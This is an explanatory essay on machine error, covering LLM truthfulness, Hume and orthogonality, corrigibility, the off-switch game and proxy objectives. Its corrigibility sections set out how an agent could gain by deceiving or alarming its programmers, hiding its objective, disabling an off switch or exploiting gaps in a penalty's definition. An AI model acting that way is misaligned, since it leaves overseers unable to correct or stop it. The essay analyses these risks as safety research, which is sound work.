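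In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look for such a function in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions, and have the model answer each one several times. Workers rank the answers by stated norms, which typically include truthfulness. The developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the state of the world then partly determines which answers are rewarded, so the language model acquires the further function of producing true statements, though it still works by predicting tokens. On this view, "Sydney" misrepresents. A model could have this function and often fail at it, just as prey animals often react to predators that aren't there.

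The weak point in this argument is the step from rankings to truth. An answer earns its reward by scoring well with the reward model. The scores depend on which answers the workers preferred, and those preferences depend on the workers' beliefs, which the facts only partly determined. Neander's antelopes raise the same difficulty, because training favoured the model for its place in this whole chain. Someone who reasons as Neander does about the frog would ask what the training could detect. Where the workers were misinformed, it could detect that they liked an answer but not whether the answer was true, so "Sydney" might not be an error. Someone who follows Millikan would ask what made such answers useful enough for people to keep building and using the model. For factual questions, the natural reply is that the answers were true, though some users may also come back for flattery.

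The chain is shorter in areas where rules settle the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention games, and developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems that another program can check. A wrong answer there fails the same test that shaped the weights. A prompt can also set a temporary standard. Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 examples of colour words paired with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen, then asked it for the numbers for other colours. Wrong numbers are an error at that task, even if pre-training never gave the model that job.

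In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) raises a different objection, that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble with states that are wrong in the same way every time. For example, if objects turn out to have no colours, all our experiences of colour are false. A model that always answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would be a similar test. Its answer would reliably match what most people write, and on a theory that ties meaning to what a state reliably tracks, that may have to count as success.

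Theories based on selection also make error depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by chance. On the standard versions of these theories, Swampman's states have no functions and no meanings. The same would be true of a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. A model using those numbers would print "Sydney" in the same places as the trained model without misrepresenting anything. Some philosophers avoid this result by basing function on what a part would contribute now, but critics have attacked that account too.

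### A translation that called Russia Mordor

In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian for "Russia" into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. It also rendered the name of Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". The system had picked up language that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) has an imaginary class debate whether this was an error.

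Tau, a pupil who believes in mathematical proofs of correctness, says that the program made no mistake, because it followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Omega replies that the real specification must have been to translate well and accurately. Tau calls that a marketing slogan. The teacher suggests looking at how Google fixed the problem. Beta reasons that if Google only removed the offending text, the training data was an unsuitable input and the programmers made no mistake, but if Google changed the algorithm, the programmers did make one. Epsilon finds it strange that a later repair should decide what went wrong earlier.

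Epsilon is right to object. A repair is evidence of what Google wanted, but Google could have wanted an accurate translation without repairing anything. By Dennett's reasoning about Panama, choosing a system for a new job can change what counts as an error from then on, but not what its earlier outputs meant. Tau is right that the output followed the specification, if the specification includes the training data. But the output did not do what the service was intended to do, because people use a translator to find out what a text means. "Mordor" may even have referred to the right country, since some Ukrainians used the word that way, but the translation was still an error in that it turned a neutral name into an insult.

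### Where the words get their meaning

An output might get its meaning from the language it is in, whatever the network's function. Rhee (2026) describes two arguments for this view in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things. Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of a name through a chain of uses, just as people can refer to Napoleon when they have only heard or read about him. If this is right, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false even if the model's only function is to continue text. Rhee accepts the point about inheritance but thinks that reference also involves a pattern of use, such as distinguishing Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. He concludes that a model may have a derivative kind of reference, without human understanding.

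Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If so, "Sydney" would not, strictly speaking, be false. They accept that outputs seem meaningful and that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Presumably readers can also gain false beliefs from them, so an output could still mislead people even if the machine had made no error of conclusion.

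In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models produce bullshit in at least the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Their complaint therefore covers true answers as well as false ones. A model could be indifferent to truth in this way even if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument implies, training it to be truthful makes truth one of its functions. A thermometer, for example, has the function of showing the right temperature but doesn't care whether it does.

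### Whether derived meaning is enough

Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, attributes AI errors in general, from self-driving car crashes to racist chatbots, to a lack of understanding. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had blamed such errors on systems that fit curves to data without reasoning about causes. Bishop replies that causal reasoning would not fix them, because a machine that only computes can't understand anything. He draws on John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies without understanding them.

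Bishop also wrote that AI had made almost no progress in applying knowledge from one domain to another. That claim is now out of date. By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière could describe single models that translated, summarised, wrote code and solved simple mathematics problems. The argument about understanding doesn't depend on performance, so it explains particular errors poorly. If no computer understands anything, a computer that answers "Canberra" understands no more than one that answers "Sydney", and we need something else to explain why one of them is wrong.

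A machine doesn't need understanding to produce an error. An encyclopedia understands nothing, and all its meaning comes from its writers and readers, but it can still contain a false entry. The entry remains false if someone puts the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. This derived meaning is enough to make an output false, which is all that Turing's definition of an error of conclusion requires, but it isn't enough to make the error a lapse on the machine's part. Josefa Toribio distinguishes "cognitive error" from "mindless misrepresentation", in which a system gets something wrong without malfunctioning but can't bear responsibility for it. Calling a machine irrational is a further step. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) suggest approaching that judgement as social scientists approach puzzling behaviour in other cultures,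 where an explanation that doesn't involve reason at all is sometimes better.

Derived meaning is harder to apply to internal states that nobody reads. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It nevertheless seems to have developed an internal representation of the board, which it uses to predict legal moves. No designer assigned meanings to those internal states, and no player relies on them. Suppose one of them marks a square as black when the disc there is white. If training gave that state the function of tracking the board, the network has already misrepresented the position. If it didn't, there may be no error until the network outputs an illegal move.

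## Whether an agent can be mistaken about its own goal

A network that marks a white disc as black may be wrong about the board, and an agent can be wrong about itself in the same way. If a chess program's objective rewards captures and the program prints "My goal is to protect my pieces", the sentence is false. It is harder to say whether a goal can itself be a mistake, so that an agent could know every relevant fact, choose the best means to its goal, carry them out perfectly and still be in error.

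### Hume's answer

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that an agent cannot be mistaken about its own goal. He used "passion" for anything that moves a person to act, from anger to calm desires such as kindness to children. He thought reason can only discover things, such as the total of a sum or the cause of an event, and that these discoveries don't move anyone who doesn't already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt. If he didn't care about the debt, the total wouldn't make him do anything.

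Hume also argued that a passion can't be false, because it doesn't represent anything. A belief is a kind of copy of the world, and it is false when it differs from the world. A man's anger no more represents something than his height does.

Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. Even then, he thought, the judgement is at fault and not the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop longing for it when he learns that it doesn't. If no false judgement is involved, Hume held, it is not contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

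On this view, a machine with a fixed objective can have false information, choose poor means, or fail to carry out what it chose, as in Norman's slips. But the objective isn't a claim about anything, so it can't be false. When the toy chess program loses its queen for a rook, it has chosen poor means. When it captures a rook and allows checkmate, it has made no mistake that Hume would recognise, because the capture scored highest by its objective. Its owner wanted something else, but the owner's wishes are not part of the objective.

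### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is a related claim about artificial agents. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a machine could plan brilliantly and have making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If Hume is right, getting better at these things gives an agent no reason to drop a final goal.

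Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, nevertheless classify some of an artificial moral agent's errors as mistakes about goals. They distinguish an *instrumental mistake*, which comes from the agent's beliefs about the world, from a *mistake of intention*, which concerns its goals or the limits on how it may pursue them. An agent limited to a certain weight of material would make a mistake of intention if it stayed within the limit but used the wrong material, such as a cat.

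Both of Hume's faults are instrumental mistakes. A mistake of intention is a mistake only by the standard of the people who set the goal. Badea and Artus come close to accepting this when they say that a machine's surprising reading of a rule can be valid even though people disapprove of it. They compare this to the flying wedge in American football, in which a team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it until the game's authorities banned it for being dangerous and making the game dull. The players who used it understood the rules, but they spoiled something that people valued in the game and perhaps hadn't noticed until they lost it.

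As a partial remedy, Badea and Artus suggest giving machines goals that depend on people's opinions, such as being trusted. This would bring human judgement into the objective, but a machine can also gain trust by deceiving people.

### Norms that nobody can break

Some philosophers think Hume's view undermines even the advice to choose good means. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Korsgaard argued that Hume's followers can't explain how the principle "take the means to your ends" could guide anyone.

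Suppose Ann says that she wants to keep her teeth. She knows that she needs a dentist and can afford one, but she stays at home because she dreads the drill. She seems to violate the principle that people should take the means to their ends. But if a person's end is whatever she is most strongly moved to pursue, then Ann's end is to avoid the drill, and staying at home is an effective means to it. On this view she would have followed the principle whatever she did, and Korsgaard objects that a principle nobody can violate is not a norm.

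A follower of Hume can point out that Ann might have chosen badly through ignorance, for example by trusting a useless toothpaste. Korsgaard would count this as an error about causes. It doesn't show that Ann could know what her end required and still fail to do it. To find fault with Ann in the original case, we must say that keeping her teeth was in some sense her end, whatever she most wanted at the time. According to *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, the principle of taking the means therefore can't stand alone, since Ann isn't obliged to pursue the means to an end unless something obliges her to have that end.

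*Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* compares the Humean theory, as its critics see it, to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who is never disobeyed because he commands only what would happen anyway, such as the sun setting at its usual hour. The comparison is fair only if the theory identifies a person's ends with what she does. A Humean could instead identify them with her lasting desires. A moment of fear can override those desires, so Ann could fail by her own standard. Korsgaard could still ask why the lasting desire should have authority over the fear.

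Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that beliefs and desires alone don't explain rational action, and that rational agents also have a capacity to choose for themselves. But he questions whether choosing an end must involve endorsing it as good. People who give in to temptation can be good at taking the means to ends they reject. A man who thinks he shouldn't drink, for example, may plan carefully how to get a drink.

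Douglas Lavin examined Korsgaard's premise, which he called the error constraint, in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004). He distinguished two readings of it. The weaker requires that some possible act would count as breaking the norm, while the stronger requires that each agent under the norm be capable of breaking it. A being that always does what reason requires, such as Kant's holy will, could be subject to a norm in the weaker sense but not the stronger, because the norm could rule out acts that the being is unable to perform. Lavin doubted that the stronger reading follows merely from the idea of a norm. Without that reading, the fact that Ann can't violate a principle would not by itself show that the principle is empty.

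### A man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that some aims are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. His preference has neither of Hume's two faults, but it still seems irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

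The example is awkward for Hume, but it doesn't settle the matter. When Tuesday comes, the man minds the agony as much as anyone would. One could say his fault is that his Monday and Tuesday preferences conflict, and that neither is irrational alone. Parfit would answer that the man causes the conflict himself by drawing an arbitrary distinction between future Tuesdays and other days. That answer assumes that we can use reason to judge a distinction arbitrary, which Hume denied.

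Bostrom concluded that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with Parfit's example. The man in the example might be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at predicting events and making plans. An artificial agent with a strange final goal could likewise be less than fully rational and just as capable. So proving that some final goals are irrational would give people a reason to criticise such an agent, but it would not ensure that the agent changed its goal.

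### Fixed objectives and resistance to correction

Engineers therefore can't count on a capable machine to notice that it has the wrong objective and drop it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire.

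Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned this warning into a criticism of how his field defines its task. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarises his account of the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and let it optimise. Russell argues that no objective people write down fully captures what they want, and that a powerful optimiser will exploit the difference. One of his examples is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In another, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person, because that is the quickest way to test drugs.

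People could put up with a bad objective if they could always replace it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argued that a capable agent would by default have an incentive to stop them. Suppose an agent maximises a quantity U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different quantity, U\*. If they switch it to U\*, it will produce less U than it could have, so by its only standard the switch is a loss. The agent correctly believes that the programmers intended U\*, but that belief gives it no reason to cooperate. It may even score better by hiding its objective until they can no longer correct it.

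This argument applies to agents that can consider such options. The owner of the toy chess program can add the king's value to its objective without trouble, because the program compares only chess moves. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) warns against assuming too quickly that an agent will do whatever would serve its goal. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals might likewise accept correction even where resisting would advance one of them. He is disputing the stronger claim that artificial agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which he thinks its defenders haven't established.

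Thorstad also gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence against the view that an advanced system must take instructions as literally as Midas's wish was taken. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do, since the model only answered a hypothetical question. The example also does not address the argument about U and U\*, in which the agent understands the programmers perfectly.

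### The price of pressing a button

Soares and colleagues argue that subtracting points whenever the agent deceives people or blocks its off switch leaves its incentive to do so in place and rewards a search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare this solution to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

They studied a simpler problem instead. An agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press the button, the agent receives the score for its normal work. If they press it and the agent shuts down, the agent receives a fixed reward, c, and the difficulty is choosing c.

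Suppose normal work scores 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button, in which case the agent scores c. If the agent does nothing about the button, its expected score is 5 + 0.5c. It can also use two forms of manipulation, each of which lowers the score for normal work to 9.

- By reassuring the programmers falsely, the agent can cut the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is higher than 5 + 0.5c if c is below 7.75.
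- By alarming them, it can raise the chance to 90%. Its expected score is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is higher than 5 + 0.5c if c is above 10.25.

Soares and colleagues proved in general that the agent gains by preventing a press if c is too low and by causing one if c is too high. In the second case, it might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press the button. In this example, setting c at 10, the most the agent could earn by working, removes both incentives. The agent is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed, and loses a little by manipulating anyone.

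But indifference also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions they wanted: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build other agents only if they obey the button too, and otherwise do its normal job.

### The off-switch game

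*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two alternatives to making an agent indifferent to shutdown. Designers can build an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen, so it makes no plans to avoid being shut down. Or they can make the agent uncertain about its own reward, so that it treats a human's decision to shut it down as evidence about what is worth doing.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) analysed the approach based on uncertainty. In their game, a robot's objective is to maximise value for a human, but the robot isn't sure what the human values. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the human decide whether to stop it.

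Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which, and the robot doesn't.

Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4

Deferring to a human who stops only bad actions: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot gains 4 on average by deferring, because the human prevents a loss of 20 that would occur one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human never lowers the robot's expected payoff, and raises it whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't hurt a decision-maker who uses it properly.

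But people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. At an error rate of 40%, this is 3.2, which is less than the 4 that the robot gets by acting at once. The two options have equal value at an error rate of one third.

| Human's error rate | Uncertain robot: act | Uncertain robot: defer | Robot certain of +10: act | Robot certain of +10: defer |
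| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 | **8** | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 4 | **7.4** | **10** | 9.5 |
| 33⅓% | 4 | 4 | **10** | 6.7 |
| 40% | **4** | 3.2 | **10** | 6 |

The last two columns show why certainty matters. A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 has nothing to learn from the human, so it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfectly rational one, and it does worse by deferring to anyone who might wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that when a robot is certain what the human wants, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

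The flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, the human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time and allows the harmful one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, so the robot should defer. If β is 20, deferring is worth about 3.9, and the robot should act without deferring. Their example of someone who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

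The human's choice is useful to the robot because it depends on whether the action is good. Uncertainty alone is not enough to make the robot defer. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, leaving the switch exposed would be worth half of 4, or 2, and the robot would do better to disable it.

This does not contradict Hume, because the robot is certain of its final end, which is to do what is valuable for the human. It is uncertain only about which actions achieve that end, which is a matter of fact, so what would otherwise be a wrong goal becomes a false belief. The robot's plan to act, like Hume's longing for the fruit, disappears when someone corrects the belief behind it.

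Making a robot uncertain about its goal has a drawback even when it works. A robot that is much less sure of its goal than its evidence warrants will defer when it should act, or switch itself off when it could be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the robot's picture of people is wrong

The robot in the game estimates the probabilities correctly and has a correct account of how human choices reveal human values. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would help if programmers got this account wrong. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by complaining if it does something alarming. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and change its plans based on the results. But it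 would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Carey (2017) built this doubt into a game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does. In Carey's game, one action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. The human knows the true value and advises the robot. One time in ten, a sign error in the robot's reward function turns the −50 into +54.

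The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no advice can change its choice. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of games add at most 1.9, because no game is worth more than 2. The human therefore loses on average, whatever she says. Adding an option to shut down after the first step doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that instruction too.

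Forcing the robot to shut down on command does help. The human can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, it will do so and the losses will return. Carey also tried compensating the robot for shutting down. Whether this worked depended on whether avoiding the button slightly lowered or slightly raised the robot's reward.

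A wrong starting estimate can do the same damage as a sign error. Suppose, in the off-switch example, that the robot estimates the chance of harm at 0.1% when it is 20%, and that the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.97 and deferring 9.49, so it acts. With the correct 20%, acting is worth 4 and deferring 7.4. Even if the robot heard the human say "stop", it would raise its estimate of the chance of harm to only about 2% and conclude that she had probably made a mistake.

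One proposed safeguard has the robot obey for a while, check how well it predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if it predicts them badly. Carey replied that a robot may be unable to tell a particular good action from a bad one, in which case it will predict every order correctly and then perform the bad one.

Carey's examples leave the robot in the same position as the agent that maximises U. The faulty robot is wrong about what the human values, but it cannot find this out because it interprets everything she does through the faulty function. Ignoring her is correct according to that function. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can check separately, rather than on the whole system being free of errors. He thought such a module could probably fit within the CIRL framework.

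Another objection applies even to a robot with no bugs. As it learns, it becomes more certain about its objective, and its reason for deferring shrinks towards nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, called this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot could learn the action's value for free in some other way, it could disable the switch, investigate, and act only if the action was good. This would be worth 8, compared with 7.4 for deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time.

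If the robot's conclusions are correct, this does no harm by the standard of what the human wants, because the robot does what she would have chosen without her mistakes. A robot like Carey's is dangerous once it finishes learning, because it is confident but wrong, and people can no longer stop it when they most need to. The designers can't tell from a robot's confidence which of the two kinds they have built.

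### Later versions of the problem

Later papers have refined the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it as a game in which chance picks the action's value at the start and only the human learns the result, so game theorists can apply standard methods for players with different information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats it as a game in which one player has to infer what the other knows from the other's behaviour, and allows for humans with limited rationality. These versions describe more carefully what the robot can learn from a human, but they still need a correct account of how the human's choices relate to her preferences.

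Nayebi (2026) recommends corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values as a whole, because engineers would not have to specify everything people care about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares's conditions across a certain class of decision problems, if the agent only maximises its expected total reward. The problems in this class include an action that shuts the agent down for good, with a reward of 0 from then on. The result leaves open whether a reward function could meet all five conditions in a particular case, such as the example above with c set at 10.

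The paper gets around the proof by using several reward functions in strict order of priority. The agent compares its options by the most important safety reward and considers the next reward only to break ties. The task reward comes after the safety rewards. If disabling the off switch would earn a million task points and leaving it alone would earn none, the agent leaves it alone, because no number of task points can make up for a loss on a higher reward. If the rewards were instead combined in a single weighted sum, a large enough task reward could outweigh any fixed penalty.

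This addresses the size of the penalty but not its definition. If the engineers' definition of disabling the switch leaves out some method of doing it, an option that uses that method can tie with obedience on every safety reward. The agent then chooses between them by task reward.

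## Mathematical results on error, objectives and intentions

If an engineer's definition of "disabling the off switch" omits one way of doing it, a capable optimiser may find that way, even if the gap looks small. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied how much harm such gaps can do, why trained systems fall short even of the objectives they were given, and whether an observer could infer a goal from behaviour.

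### Three parts of a shortfall

The toy chess program fell 4 points short of its own objective because it looked only one move ahead. A system that learns from examples can fall short in other ways. Suppose a shop sells square rugs at £1 per square metre. They come in two equally common sizes, with sides of 1 and 2 metres, so the prices are £1 and £4. A program has to learn to predict the price from the side length, s. Its written objective is to minimise L, the sum of its squared errors on the two sizes. The designer allows only rules of the form θs, where training adjusts the number θ. The training data happens to contain only small rugs, and training starts at θ = 0 and stops a little early, at θ = 0.9.

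| Rule | Price for 1 m | Price for 2 m | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f\*, the best rule of any kind: s² | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| f₁, the best rule of the allowed form: 1.8s | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| f₂, the allowed rule that best fits the training data: 1.0s | 1 | 2 | 4.00 |
| f₃, the rule that training produced: 0.9s | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.85 |

Learning theorists split the total shortfall into three parts:

L(f₃) − L(f\*) = [L(f₃) − L(f₂)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₁) − L(f\*)]

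4.85 = 0.85 + 3.20 + 0.80

The 0.80 is *approximation error*, which arises because no rule of the form θs fits both prices. The 3.20 is *estimation error*, which comes from training on unrepresentative rugs. The 0.85 is *optimisation error*, because training stopped before it reached the best fit. (This is a narrower use of the term than in the chess example, where it covered the whole shortfall.)

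Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that all three errors are above zero in any realistic system, so no trained system fully satisfies its objective. Neural networks can match a broad class of functions exactly only in the limit of infinite size. Training data is finite and often biased. Developers have limited computing power and often stop training early on purpose. Maier, Maier and David conclude that every image classifier must misclassify some images, however well its developers chose the objective.

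They wrongly treat each of the three terms as zero or more, when the optimisation term can be negative. If training on the rugs starts at θ = 2 and stops at 1.5 on its way down to 1, L is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. That is 2.75 lower than for the rule that fits the training data perfectly, because stopping early offsets most of the increase in L caused by the unrepresentative data. The conclusion still holds, since no rule of the allowed form can get L below 0.80. Whenever approximation error is above zero, the system misses its objective.

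Whether approximation error is above zero depends on the task. If the designer had allowed rules of the form θs², one small rug would have been enough to learn the right price for both sizes, and all three errors could have been zero. So the claim is a well-supported generalisation about hard tasks, and mathematics alone doesn't guarantee it. A shortfall above zero can also be too small to matter.

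### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The best rule for pricing rugs makes no errors because the length of a rug's side determines its price. Most information does not determine the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on the day of an outdoor concert. A tent costs £100, and rain without a tent would cost £500. The expected cost of going without one is 0.1 × £500 = £50, which is less than the price of the tent, so the organiser goes without. It then rains, and the organiser loses £500.

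She has lost £500, but if her objective was to keep average costs down, she made the right decision. Hiring a tent after every such forecast would cost twice as much in the long run. The forecaster may not have made a mistake either, since it should rain after about one in ten 10% forecasts. To fault the forecaster, we would have to look at many of these forecasts and find that it rained after, say, 30% of them.

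The three-part split measures how far a system falls short of the best possible rule. Where the information is incomplete, even that rule will get some cases wrong, so a machine can be wrong about the facts and have no shortfall.

### Exact answers to slightly different questions

Numerical analysts, who study how computers approximate mathematical answers, measure error in two ways. Suppose a calculator that keeps three decimal places gives 1.414 as the positive root of x² = 2. The *forward error* is the difference between this answer and the true root, 1.41421…, which is about 0.0002. But 1.414² is 1.999396, so 1.414 is the exact root of a slightly different equation, x² = 1.999396. The *backward error* is the difference between the equation someone asked about and the one the answer solves exactly, which here is about 0.0006.

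Backward error is useful because the input is often uncertain. If the 2 was an area that someone measured to the nearest 0.01, the true area could just as well be 1.999396, and a more accurate root would add nothing. In *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018) list two sources of error in scientific computing besides rounding: the model simplifies the world, and the numerical method only approximates the model's solution. Some tasks don't have a precise right answer. In one of their examples, a step counter reported 19 steps, and when they replaced 5% of its motion readings with zeros, the count stayed fairly close to 19.

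Any wrong answer to one problem is the right answer to some other problem. For example, 5 is an exact root of x² = 25, but it is still wrong as a root of x² = 2. The same difficulty arises with Dewhurst's worn logic gate, because whatever the gate did was correct under some rule. Backward error is more informative because it measures how much the original problem must change for the answer to be exact.

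This is only an analogy when applied to a machine with an objective, but it describes misspecification well. When the toy chess program took the rook and allowed checkmate, it gave an exact answer to "Which move wins the most material?", but its owner had meant to ask which move would help win the game.

A small change to a problem can change its answer much more. The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has the single root 1. If the constant term becomes 0.9999, the roots are 0.99 and 1.01. Each differs from the original root by 0.01, a hundred times the change in the constant term. So a written objective can be very close to the intended one and still have a best answer that is far from the intended answer.

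### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Suppose a timetabling program divides a school's 10 weekly teaching hours into a hours of test practice and b hours of everything else. The school wants to maximize √a + √b, where each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. But the written objective is √a alone, because test scores are easy to measure. An objective that stands in for what people want is called a *proxy*.

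| Hours of test practice, a | Everything else, b | Written objective, √a | Intention, √a + √b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | **4.47** |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | **3.16** | 3.16 |

At first the program helps, because pupils were getting too little test practice. The intended value rises until a = 5 and then falls, but the written objective keeps rising, so someone who watched only the written objective would miss the decline. By a = 9.9, the loss to the other subjects from further test practice is about ten times the gain.

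In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens in general. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all increasing forever. The human gives a robot a fixed objective that includes only some of these attributes. The robot then increases the objective as far as the resources allow.

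They first proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final. This is why b ends at 0 in the timetable.

They point out that this may do no harm. If the school had wanted 2a + b, spending all 10 hours on test practice would have been the best timetable. To prove that harm must follow, they add two further conditions. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for any level of value u, the possible states that give the human at least u must form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

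The proof starts with any level u, however low, and the set of all possible states worth at least u to the human. Because this set is compact, one of its states scores highest by the written objective. From that state, the robot could score higher still by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a mentioned one. The new state outscores every state in the set, so it must lie outside the set and be worth less than u to the human. As the robot approaches the highest score it can reach, its score also exceeds the highest in the set, so the human again gets less than u. Since u could be any number, the loss has no limit if the omitted attribute can keep falling.

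In the timetable example, the loss is limited because b can't fall below 0 and the intended value can't fall below 3.16. An unlimited loss requires something that can keep getting worse, such as a debt. If b can go below zero while a + b stays at 10, the intention could be −2^(−a) − 2^(−b) and the objective only −2^(−a). At a = 5 and b = 5, the intended value is about −0.06. At a = 15 and b = −5, it is about −32. Raising a to 20 lowers b to −10 and the intended value to about −1,024, while improving the written objective by only about 0.00003.

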